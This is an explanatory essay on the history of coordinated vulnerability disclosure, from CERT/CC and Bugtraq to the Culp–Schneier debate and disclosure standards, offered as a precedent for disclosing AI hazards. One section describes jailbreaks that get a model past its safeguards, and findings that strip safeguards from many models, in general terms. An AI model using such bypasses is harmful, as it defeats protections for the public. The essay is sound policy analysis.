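# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security as a precedent for disclosing AI hazards

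## One finder, one dangerous fact: the problem that disclosure rules address

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. The person, team or AI system that discovers the flaw is called the finder. Vendors, the companies and volunteers who make or maintain a product, discover many of the flaws in their own work, but outsiders discover some too and must decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when. The vendor needs the details to write a fix, and users need at least some of them to protect themselves in the meantime, but an attacker could use the same details to break in. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the security community's usual way of handling this decision. The finder first reports the flaw privately, then publishes it once a fix exists or an agreed or announced date has arrived. People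 who discover dangerous facts about AI systems face a similar decision and have borrowed from CVD.

Suppose a finder notices that a popular file-sharing program lets any stranger read every file on the server. She could tell no one. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, lists some ordinary reasons for doing nothing in its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017): the finder is busy, the code belongs to someone else, or the product has reached the end of its life.

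More often she will tell the vendor, who is usually best placed to write a fix. If the vendor does not answer, or if dozens of vendors ship the same faulty component, she can go to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to the affected vendors and helps set the publication date. CERT/CC has long been such a coordinator. In the United States, some of this work has recently moved into government. On 17 September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its own reporting system to replace VINCE, the platform CERT/CC had hosted since 2020, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026).

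A government that learns of a vulnerability may help fix it or may keep it secret. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to share and patch flaws that AI systems discover (Hale 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). But the US government also has a procedure for withholding some vulnerabilities for use in offensive operations. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that this procedure needs to change because AI will find a flood of new flaws. A finder therefore has good reason to ask which government office will read the report.

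She could also sell what she found. Many vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays finders for reports, usually under rules about what they may publish. Other buyers want the flaw because nobody has fixed it, and they or their customers will use it to attack someone. Or she could post the details online tonight.

Whichever she picks, other people will have decisions to make too. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes CVD as a loop in which each participant keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs to know what, and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". A vendor who receives the report must decide whether to warn other vendors with the same code, and a coordinator must decide how many of those vendors to include. Deployers, the people who run the software, have to install the fix, and CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* puts their work last in the process,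 after the public announcement. During the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation, attackers may know about a vulnerability that is still open on many machines.

The finder can also be an AI. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

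Most finders' policies are forms of secrecy, full disclosure, or coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Under secrecy, those who know about the flaw tell no one, hoping that attackers won't find it. A vendor may relax this slightly by telling only its own customers, which works if it can reach them all but fails for open-source or very widely used products. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything as early as possible, typically with code that demonstrates the attack, so that users can defend themselves, other researchers can check the finding, and customers can demand a fix. The security community argued over this policy throughout the 1990s. CVD falls between the two. It often involves an embargo, during which those told of the flaw agree to keep it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. Sometimes it also involves a disclosure deadline, a date announced in advance on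 which the finder publishes whether or not a fix exists.

These policies differ in timing, but a finder can also vary how much detail she discloses. She might announce that the file-sharing program has a serious hole and explain how to switch off the affected feature, but withhold the demonstration code. CERT/CC calls this limited disclosure and says the purpose is to slow attackers down long enough to get a fix written and installed.

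Counting the break-ins that result from secrecy is close to impossible, which makes it hard to show whether secrecy or disclosure leads to fewer. CERT/CC notes that data on the outcomes of non-disclosure are hard to find because the flaws are, by definition, out of public view. Much of the argument has therefore rested on reasoning about incentives and error.

### The most optimistic finder decides for everyone

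Early publication would be a danger even if no finder wanted fame or bore the vendor a grudge. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when any one of several people can take a harmful action alone, someone will take it too often, even if they all care only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

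Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one case. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They pieced the mechanism together and published it, judging that the gain in public scrutiny outweighed the help to countries that wanted such a bomb. It is hard to say whether they were right, and Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know. The case matters for the argument because one party's decision to publish ended the secrecy, even though four governments had chosen to keep it.

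The model behind the argument is short. Publishing has some true value, positive or negative, which nobody knows. Each finder forms an estimate that equals the true value plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate comes out above zero. Suppose that publishing would in fact do more harm than good, and let p be the chance that a given finder wrongly thinks the opposite. She holds back with probability 1 − p. If there are n finders and their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

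1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 5% and n = 20, each finder gets the question right 19 times out of 20, but the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With one finder it would be 5%, and with five, about 23%. To reduce the risk from twenty finders to that from one, each would have to cut her chance of error from 5% to about 0.25%.

No finder in this example is biased towards publishing. They are as likely to overestimate the value of publishing as to underestimate it, so the average of their estimates would be a rather good guide. But whether the fact is published depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of twenty tends to be well above the truth. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

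How well the 64% figure applies to software depends on whether people err independently and on n, the number who know of the flaw. Independence is the less certain of the two. Security researchers read the same advisories and talk to each other, so they will often be wrong together. If all twenty always erred together, the risk would fall back to 5%. Twenty people rarely discover the same flaw separately, though independent rediscovery does happen. But n also includes everyone the finder and the vendor have told. CISA and four partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain warned in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, since any party who knows of the flaw can disclose it. Some leaks will be accidental, which the model leaves out, but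 the risk is calculated the same way.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a person in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's excess tendency to act. They describe several ways to do this.

The obvious solution is for the finders to pool their evidence and reasoning. They may come to agree, and if they don't, they at least know that they disagree. But whether to talk may be what they disagree about. A finder cannot ask a public mailing list whether anyone else has noticed the hole in the file-sharing program without revealing that it exists. She may also not know who the other finders are.

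She could instead correct her own estimate, much as a sensible bidder lowers a bid. She asks how good publication would look if she were the most optimistic person able to do it and everyone else had decided against it. She doesn't need to communicate with the others, only to guess how many people could publish. The correction can be large. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. The paper acknowledges that real people will seldom manage such a calculation, partly because the value of publishing a secret does not come as a number.

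The remaining option is deference, summed up in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A finder may still believe that publication is right, but she follows the decision that a shared procedure produces. Almost any procedure helps. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, because one arbitrary person is equally likely to err in either direction, though it wouldn't prevent that person's own mistakes. More serious candidates are a majority vote, a guess at the result of such a vote, or deference to existing laws and customs. In a precedent from biology, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

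CVD looks like this kind of deference. A finder who hands her report to a coordinator, or waits out a standard period that she would not have chosen for this flaw, reduces the influence of her own optimism on the decision. The fit is imperfect because nothing compels her to defer, and finders who don't follow the rule can still publish.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle of conformity, which is that it is not clear that following it would have done good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not, so an imaginary vote among his peers would have gone against him. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* reads this as a concession that the historical record does not support the principle, which is a little stronger than what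 the paper grants. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that an electorate that included outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg. They also point out that people in the past may have been far too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

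This last reply matters for software because it makes the right amount of deference depend on whether other pressures favour disclosure or silence, and vendors mostly push for silence.

### The vendor's veto

The curse also works in reverse. When an action needs everyone's consent, any one party can block it, so the most pessimistic judgement prevails instead of the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example, and note that the mathematics is identical with the sign reversed. Suppose that twenty vendors ship the same faulty component, that this time publication would do good, and that each vendor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If each vendor can block publication, the chance that at least one does is again 64%.

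The outcome will often be worse in practice, because the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. CERT/CC, however, mentions trade secrets and bad press among the reasons some vendors prefer no disclosure at all. A vendor that can delay publication indefinitely has little to lose by delaying the fix as well, and customers who do not know about the flaw cannot ask for a fix.

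Meanwhile the flaw remains unfixed, and others may know about it. CISA and its partners advise that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may discover the flaw independently. They also tell vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. Users are much less likely to install an update if they haven't been told what it is for. The Stack's *When irresponsible disclosure becomes the only responsible option* argues more bluntly that publication is how the community holds vendors to account and how defenders stay informed, and that a process ending with a private fix therefore omits an essential step.

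A workable rule therefore has to restrain both a finder who would publish too soon and a vendor who would never publish. One attempt is to announce a deadline in advance, so that the finder waits before publishing but the vendor can't make her wait indefinitely.

### From software flaws to AI hazards

The argument so far does not depend on the secret being about software. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined the general term, "information hazard", as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that can do harm or help someone else do it. This definition excludes lies and mistakes, which do harm in other ways. Identifying an information hazard does not settle whether to publish, because Bostrom catalogued the harms and expressly did not weigh them against the benefits of openness.

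Three of the hazards Bostrom distinguishes are relevant here. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or working attack code. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a capable person can fill in. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough, as with the first nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which public facts are useful, saving an attacker the search. Withholding attack code, as in limited disclosure, therefore addresses the data hazard but may leave the other two in place. Bostrom also observes that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them will infer that there is something worth having.

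The AI discoveries that raise this problem come in roughly three forms, and they resemble a software flaw to very different degrees.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that a model which normally refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent explains it. A universal jailbreak does this across a wide range of harmful requests. A jailbreak closely resembles a software flaw as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer, like a software vendor, can receive a private report and strengthen the safeguards. Once people have downloaded copies of the model, the developer cannot force a repair onto those copies.

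A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause serious harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities. The model is working properly, perhaps better than anyone expected, and defenders may want the same skill. The finder is often the developer, and in that case the advice to tell the vendor first doesn't help. The people who most need a warning maintain the software that the model could attack, and there may be thousands of them. Warning them also tells them, and anyone they talk to, that such a model can exist, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

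A hazardous research finding is a result or method that would help people do harm if it spread, such as a technique that strips the safeguards from many developers' models at once. Such a finding may have no vendor. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes an early case. The group had issued a notice about classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Every classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method that improves a model through many small corrections, is vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that the program mislabels them. CERT/CC then had to ask whom to coordinate with. The algorithm's inventors had not deployed the affected systems and could not repair them by publishing another paper. The developers of the affected products could have helped, but there was no easy way to identify them, or even to tell whether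 a given product used such a model.

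## Secret reports and full disclosure, 1988 to 2001

CERT/CC exists because of an emergency that no organisation was responsible for handling. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*. An informal network of users and administrators brought it under control, as the National Academies Press's *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* records.

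Later that month DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA's announcement of 13 December (DARPA, 1988) is mostly about emergencies, in which the team would put experts in touch with each other, with affected users and with the government. But DARPA also wanted a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. It argued that a coordinator was needed because there were too many kinds of machine and network for any one organisation to keep experts on all of them.

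Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram Newsletter*, recalled that people privately sent new flaws to CERT/CC, which verified them, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix was available. Vendors had no deadline, and flaws stayed secret until they were fixed, so every vendor had something close to a veto over publication.

### A one-way channel

By 1994 some of the people CERT/CC was meant to help were furious with it. Perry Metzger looked after computers at a firm with a large brokerage and trading business. When news spread of a hole in sendmail, a widely used program for delivering email, he had to decide whether to shut down work that ran over the internet. He called CERT/CC and asked whether an attacker could use the hole against a machine he couldn't connect to directly, whether removing one component would close it, and how much control it gave. According to Metzger (1994),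 CERT/CC answered each question with "We can't tell you." He asked how he could prove himself trustworthy and found there was no procedure for doing so. He eventually got what he needed from friends and from contacts at Sun, the vendor.

Others complained that nothing happened after they reported flaws. Strickland (1994), a member of a group of finders called 8lgm, wrote that a flaw in lpd, a printing program, had been common knowledge since about 1986 and that CERT/CC had never issued a warning because it considered the matter too sensitive. A better documented case began in May 1994, when a user at the University of Rochester told Sun and CERT/CC about a flaw in an automatic-reply program. Three years later that user, Bukys (1997), wrote in *SNI-18 pre-discovered in June 1994* that, as far as he knew, Sun had never patched it in the older version of its system. He had also reported another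 flaw privately in June 1994, and it appeared in a public advisory in September 1997. Some finders stopped reporting privately. Todd (1994) said that his group no longer reported to CERT/CC and that CERT/CC could learn of new flaws by reading public lists like everyone else.

CERT/CC had reluctant defenders. Vixie (1994) pointed out that attackers were usually already using a hole by the time anyone told CERT/CC about it, and he wanted defenders to get the details sooner. But nobody could tell only the defenders, or enough of them to matter, so he thought reporting holes privately came closest to doing the least harm. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, agreed with Metzger that CERT/CC had handled the sendmail hole badly, and had told it so. But Spafford (1994) also noted that response teams had little money, usually couldn't see the vendors' source code, and could be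 sued if their advice caused damage. When a team said "We can't tell you", it sometimes didn't know the answer.

These complaints come from people angry enough to write them down, and reports that CERT/CC handled quickly would have left fewer records, so the complaints cannot establish how often reports disappeared. The lack of a deadline is a different kind of evidence, because it would have weakened vendors' incentive to act however competent CERT/CC's staff were.

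### Bugtraq and the SCO patches

Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq in November 1993. The earliest messages in its archive (Bugtraq, 1993) are mostly about a CERT/CC advisory and a hole in xterm, a program for typing commands. Subscribers were trying to work out what CERT/CC had left out. The list's later moderator, Elias Levy, set out its rules in *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ*, written under the pseudonym Aleph One (1996). The rules called for detailed discussion of security holes in Unix, a family of operating systems. Subscribers could post patches, workarounds and stories about their dealings with vendors. They could also post exploits, which are programs or instructions that use a vulnerability to break in.

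Public disclosure put pressure on the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO), a Unix vendor, in late 1994. 8lgm had told SCO about flaws that let any user with an account take full control of a machine. By Strickland's account, SCO at first did not intend to patch its existing releases. On 25 November an SCO employee, Bela Lubkin, wrote to 8lgm that releasing an official fix within six weeks would be a heroic act. 8lgm announced the flaws publicly anyway, and SCO released patches on 30 November. Klaus (1994), in *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*, reposted SCO's advisory to Bugtraq and asked how long everyone would have waited if 8lgm had told only SCO and CERT/CC.

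Spafford (1994) had objected to this kind of proof a few days earlier, writing that one or two cases establish nothing and that a patch that follows a disclosure need not have been caused by it. This is right as a general warning, but the SCO case is stronger evidence than most, because Lubkin had given an estimate before publication and SCO then released the patches more than a month sooner. Lubkin (1994) called 8lgm's tactics "infoterrorism" but granted that disclosure "works". He objected to the quality of the patches, which SCO had warned customers were preliminary and not fully tested. A short delay, he said, would have produced proper ones. Strickland replied that 8lgm had offered another week if SCO could give a reason, and had received no answer.

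In its advisories that month, 8lgm announced the flaws but withheld the exploits, and it promised to publish the exploits for the SCO flaws only after the patches were out. In *full disclosure*, one subscriber, der Mouse (1994), was disappointed because he couldn't test his own system without the exploits. So the case that Klaus offered as proof of full disclosure is evidence for a milder practice, in which the vendor gets the details privately, the public learns that a flaw exists, and the discoverer makes a believable threat to publish the rest. Miller (1994) said he preferred 8lgm to CERT/CC because of that threat.

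Publication also did harm. Spafford reported that the only exploit scripts he could recall seeing in eighteen months had come from Bugtraq, including all those his group had captured from intruders. He called these intruders clumsy, and more careful ones may well have used tools that he never saw. Still, some people were clearly using what they read on the list to break into computers. Strickland answered that secrecy ends when the patch appears, whether or not anyone publishes the details. A skilled attacker can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed, while most administrators have no time to do so. 8lgm itself had just reverse-engineered one of SCO's patches in this way.

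Critics of Bugtraq felt that it had grown more restrained over the years. In July 2002 Rose (2002) announced an unmoderated alternative, the Full Disclosure list, in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure*, saying that Bugtraq had changed for the worse. Cartwright (2002), who co-founded the new list, wanted finders to tell the public and the vendor simultaneously, so that administrators could decide what to do about a flaw with no fix. A critic replied that the announcement might come at four in the morning in the vendor's time zone, while attackers were already adding the flaw to their tools.

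Greene (2002), in *Symantec's SecurityFocus buyout met with pessimism*, took the new list to be a response to the $75 million sale of SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq, to the security firm Symantec. The dates don't quite fit, because Rose announced the list on 11 July, six days before aleph1 (2002), in *Administrivia*, told Bugtraq's subscribers of the sale. The sale did increase the distrust, since Symantec's policy was to withhold exploit instructions for thirty days and to share detailed exploit code only with trusted researchers. Bugtraq kept its separate policy. The security researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched Bugtraq in August 2026, according to a press release from Bugtraq (2026).

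### Culp and the worms of 2001

People other than vendors also disliked published exploits. Marcus Ranum, who ran a company that made security products, told the Black Hat conference in July 2000 that distributing attack tools was not helping, as Route Fifty (2000) reported. Critics like him had a much stronger case the following year, when five worms (Ramen, Lion, Sadmind, Code Red and Nimda) spread across the internet and did damage that Microsoft put in the billions of dollars.

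Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which dealt with reports of flaws in the company's products. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) argued that the security community had contributed to all of these five worms by publishing exploits that served as blueprints. By "information anarchy" he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to how people might use them. He reasoned that complex software will always have vulnerabilities, so people must handle knowledge of them with care. He also rejected the supposed benefits of publishing exploits, arguing that administrators didn't need them, users didn't respond to them, and vendors would become less open if openness led to attacks.

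The evidence linking published exploits to the worms is strong. Every worm used a flaw for which someone had published an exploit, and the worms shared the exploits' techniques, in some cases with identical code and even the same file names. The worm writers had plainly read the publications. It is harder to say what they would have done without them. Culp thought that skilled people would still write worms but that novices would find it harder, which seems reasonable. *Security woes* (Lemos, 2001) reports a bolder claim, made in an interview, that the five worms settled the old argument "with actual data and conclusively".

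Culp's worms didn't settle the question, because they were all one kind of attack, the kind everyone notices. His list could not include intruders who quietly used unpublished flaws, or attacks that publication prevented by hurrying a vendor into a fix. Jericho (2001), in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, a hostile reply to Culp, claimed that exploits usually circulated among attackers well before they reached Bugtraq. Jericho had no figures either, but if he was right, some of the harm blamed on publication would have occurred anyway.

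According to Culp, all five worms used flaws for which patches were already available, in some cases for as long as a year, and Schneier did not dispute this. Few administrators had installed the patches, which counts against one argument for full disclosure, that a public exploit frightens administrators into protecting their machines. But it doesn't show that vendors would have written the patches as quickly, or at all, without the prospect of publicity.

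It also does not show that finders were publishing too early. The security company eEye told Microsoft in May 2001 about the flaw that Code Red later used, and waited until a patch was available on 18 June before publishing. Critics still blamed eEye for giving too much detail, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*. Code Red spread in July, about a month after the patch. Microsoft and its allies were now proposing that finders withhold details for thirty days after a fix. This might have given administrators about another month before Code Red, but it would not have helped with a flaw whose patch had been out for a year. Secrecy could have prevented those worms only if finders had withheld exploits for a year or more and no attacker had worked out the flaw from the patch, as Strickland had said attackers could.

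The worms are therefore better evidence about patching than about publication. Culp agreed that patches needed to be easier to install, but argued that if users were slow to protect themselves, it was even more important not to publish exploits in the meantime. That is a fair argument for withholding working attack code while users are still installing patches, but not for withholding other information about a vulnerability.

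Culp's claim that administrators don't need details also depends on timing. He compared them to people with a headache, who can take an aspirin without knowing what causes headaches. The comparison works only once a fix is available. Metzger had none when he called CERT/CC, and he needed the details to decide whether to disconnect. Even when a patch exists, an administrator may want to check it. Jericho noted that a Microsoft patch, which took ten weeks to produce and was released within weeks of Culp's essay, had made some systems crash.

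### Schneier and the unwilling vendor

Schneier, who had founded a security company, replied in November 2001. He described the danger from a vulnerability as a line on a graph. The line rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an exploit that unskilled people can use. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many machines remain unpatched. He called the area under the line the window of exposure. Culp and Schneier both wanted to reduce that area, but Culp hoped to do it by keeping the line low, while Schneier wanted patches issued sooner.

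Whether publishing a flaw does less harm than keeping it secret depends on how much danger the flaw poses in each case, and for how long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret flaw carries a danger of 1 unit a week and that the vendor, under no pressure, takes 50 weeks to fix it, for a total of 50. If publication raises the danger to 10 units a week but gets a fix in 3 weeks, the total is 30, and publication does less harm. But if the public exploit also endangers unpatched machines at 1 unit a week for 30 weeks after the fix, the total rises to 60. Secrecy then does less harm, provided that the danger after a quiet fix would have been close to zero. Neither Schneier nor Culp had measurements of these quantities; researchers estimated the effect of disclosure on patching speed only later.

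Schneier argued mainly that insecure products cost vendors little, so they neglect flaws that nobody can see and hurry to fix those reported in the newspapers. He cited the years before full disclosure, when vendors had left flaws unfixed, threatened researchers and smeared them. The SCO episode and the unpatched Sun flaw fit this account. Jericho contrasted the two days Microsoft had recently taken to deal with a published flaw in Passport, its online login service, with the ten weeks spent on the faulty patch. The comparison is not quite fair, because Microsoft ran Passport and could switch it off while it found a workaround, whereas a patch has to work on millions of other people's machines.

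Schneier thought that full disclosure had already pushed the industry to fix vulnerabilities as fast as it could. If so, a few weeks of secrecy would have done much less harm in 2001 than in 1991, which creates some tension in his use of this history. He answered that the improvement would not last without the pressure. He noticed that Culp, in his essay, asked researchers to keep quiet but never promised to fix what they reported promptly. Culp warned instead that vendors might "find other ways to protect their customers" if openness kept leading to attacks, which Schneier read as a threat.

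Schneier also held that attackers may already know of a flaw when a researcher finds it, so silence mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there really was a fire. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the finder for the flaw, but a weaker one to Culp's complaint that publishing exploits gave instructions to people who had not known how to exploit the flaw.

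Schneier's last premise was that only full details would make vendors act. A vendor could deny a vaguely described flaw, or call it theoretical if the researcher published a technical description without code. Microsoft had called flaws theoretical often enough that the hacker group L0pht's website mocked the company for it, according to ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws*. Code also lets outsiders check that a patch works. But SCO patched its flaws before 8lgm published any exploit for them. In that case, it was enough to send the vendor the details and tell the public that they existed, although a more stubborn vendor might have done nothing and bet that 8lgm wouldn't publish them.

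### What each side conceded

Schneier and Culp gave fairly similar practical advice, despite the rhetoric about anarchy and secrecy. Schneier believed in giving the vendor advance notice, which ruled out the practice of finders such as Georgi Guninski, who had given Microsoft 24 hours before publishing a flaw in its browser. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. That is a large exception for a defender of full disclosure, because it allows secrecy where a flaw is most dangerous.

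Culp wanted finders to keep looking for flaws and reporting them. Once a patch was ready, he wanted them to tell the public which products were affected, what an attacker could do and how to stay safe. He told Lemos that Microsoft was asking for self-restraint and did not want laws against posting exploits. He also accepted that vendors, including Microsoft, had to write more secure software, and that restraint would not solve the whole problem.

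Culp and Schneier could both accept a private report followed by a public account of the flaw. Similar written rules already existed, including RFPolicy, which a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy had released in June 2000. Culp and Schneier still disagreed about demonstration code, which Schneier thought necessary for research and for checking patches. They also disagreed about who should control the publication date. Culp wrote that finders should wait until the patch was complete, and he set no deadline for the vendor. Schneier wanted researchers to tell the vendor they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so.

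## Reporting procedures, coordinators and embargoes, 2000 to 2018

Before Culp and Schneier argued about who should set the publication date, two written policies had already given different answers. One was RFPolicy, which rain forest puppy (2000) announced in June in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*. Vendors had kept telling him that he had never given them a chance, or that he had ignored an unwritten rule about how many days' notice they were due. In response, he said that he would follow a written rule from then on and that others could use it if they liked.

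He revised the policy in October after receiving more than 400 suggestions. The new version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), gave a vendor five working days to answer the first email, and an automatic reply did not count. After that the vendor had to report progress at least every five working days. The finder had to help the vendor reproduce the flaw and was encouraged to delay publication if the vendor gave good reasons. A vendor could take as long as the work reasonably required if it kept in touch, but could expect the finder to publish the flaw if it went silent. He reminded vendors who thought five days too short that finders were not strictly obliged to give them any time at all.

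RFPolicy therefore penalised vendors for failing to reply, but not for taking a long time to produce a fix. This made it easy to apply, because a finder can see whether a vendor has replied but can seldom tell whether a fix needs ten weeks. However, a vendor could delay a fix for a very long time by continuing to send updates.

Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish the vulnerabilities reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish earlier if attacks had begun, and could wait longer if the repair required a change to a technical standard. ZDNet UK reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code. The new policy ended CERT/CC's practice of keeping every flaw secret until the vendor had fixed it.

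CERT/CC still follows the 45-day rule, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the reasons. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter period would not produce fixes much sooner. Keeping unfixed flaws quiet indefinitely would lead frustrated finders to publish on their own. CERT/CC can set an earlier or later date, and it does not publish every report. In 2000, the decision about timing moved to CERT/CC, which had neither written the faulty software nor found the flaw.

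### The failed internet standard

In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to turn these habits into an official document. Wysopal had earlier belonged to L0pht, the group that mocked Microsoft for calling flaws theoretical. Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted their draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards.

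Christey and Wysopal proposed giving vendors seven calendar days to acknowledge a report. They chose calendar days because working weeks and holidays differ between countries. Vendors were then to send weekly updates and try to fix the flaw within 30 days. A vendor who missed the target was to give the finder specific reasons, and a finder who saw evidence of good faith was supposed to allow more time. Without such evidence, the finder was to bring in a coordinator and work with it to announce the flaw. Once a fix was out, the vendor could ask for up to 30 more days in which nobody released details that would help someone write an exploit. They warned vendors not to rely on this last period, since an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch.

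They withdrew the draft on 18 March. The stated reason, McWilliams (2002) reported in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*, was that IETF reviewers didn't think the organisation should handle a document unrelated to technical protocols. The draft's substance also drew objections. Guninski, who had once given Microsoft 24 hours' notice, argued that vendors would use the standard to call finders irresponsible and draw attention away from their own faulty software. Christey wrote that December that even the most basic point, 30 days' notice for the vendor, had been controversial. Some researchers and administrators wanted less, and some vendors wanted more. Ten early reviewers had sent a total of 600 comments.

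So the draft would probably have struggled anywhere. Christey still regretted losing the IETF as a venue, because it was international and open to comment from anyone, and he knew of no equivalent body for human practices. He also worried that White House officials interested in the subject were forgetting how many finders were amateurs or lived outside the United States.

The Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), a group of software vendors and security companies, released its own guidelines in July 2003. In eWeek's *OIS Fights Internet Danger*, the researcher Dave Aitel said the group existed to serve its members' business model by getting rid of researchers who did not comply. Aitel ran a security company, so he was hardly neutral. But Christey, who was much friendlier to the project, had also noted that the OIS did not provide open discussion.

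The word "responsible" made agreement harder because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible, as Guninski had complained. In July 2010 Microsoft, an OIS member, replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The practice changed little. Microsoft still wanted finders to report privately and wait for a fix, and it did not accept a fixed deadline, though it allowed for early advice to the public if attacks had started. People could then argue about timing without first arguing about who was behaving responsibly.

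Two international standards followed. ISO/IEC 30111, first published in 2013, covers how a vendor handles a vulnerability internally, and ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how it receives reports and publishes information. The Software Engineering Institute (2017), the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, recommends both. Both standards are mainly instructions for vendors, who could adopt them without the agreement of finders. This may be why they succeeded where the 2002 draft had failed.

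### A report from discovery to publication

The finder of the flaw in the file-sharing program must first decide whether to report it. CERT/CC writes in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it knows of no general requirement to do so. The finder may not be a professional. The Software Engineering Institute mentions a five-year-old who got into his father's Xbox account by holding down the space bar.

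If she does report, she looks for the vendor's disclosure policy. Many vendors now have a security.txt file on their websites, in a standard format, that lists where to send reports. A good policy includes a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban a researcher who tests and reports in good faith. Her report should name the product and explain how to reproduce the flaw, ideally with a short demonstration.

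The vendor then acknowledges the report, which CISA and its partners suggested in 2026 should take two or three business days. The vendor's staff next validate the report by trying to reproduce the flaw and judging how serious it is. The vendor makes this judgement alone and may decide that there is nothing to fix. But once it declines to act, CERT/CC considers that the finder has no further obligation to the vendor, so she can publish or take the report elsewhere.

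If the vendor confirms the flaw and traces it to a component written by someone else, it has to find out who else uses that component. A coordinator usually becomes useful at this point. The coordinator may be CERT/CC, a national team such as Japan's JPCERT/CC, or sometimes a large vendor or bug bounty company. It decides whom to tell. CERT/CC generally tells people whom it trusts and who can contribute to a solution, including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected, outside experts, its own sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

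Each vendor decides how to repair its own product. It may write a patch or recommend switching off a feature for the time being. It should let the finder test the fix, since she knows the flaw best and may notice that a patch misses a variant. Meanwhile, the vendor and finder agree on a publication date. The vendor can ask for more time, but unless someone has signed a contract, CERT/CC treats the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor, one that the finder or coordinator can end.

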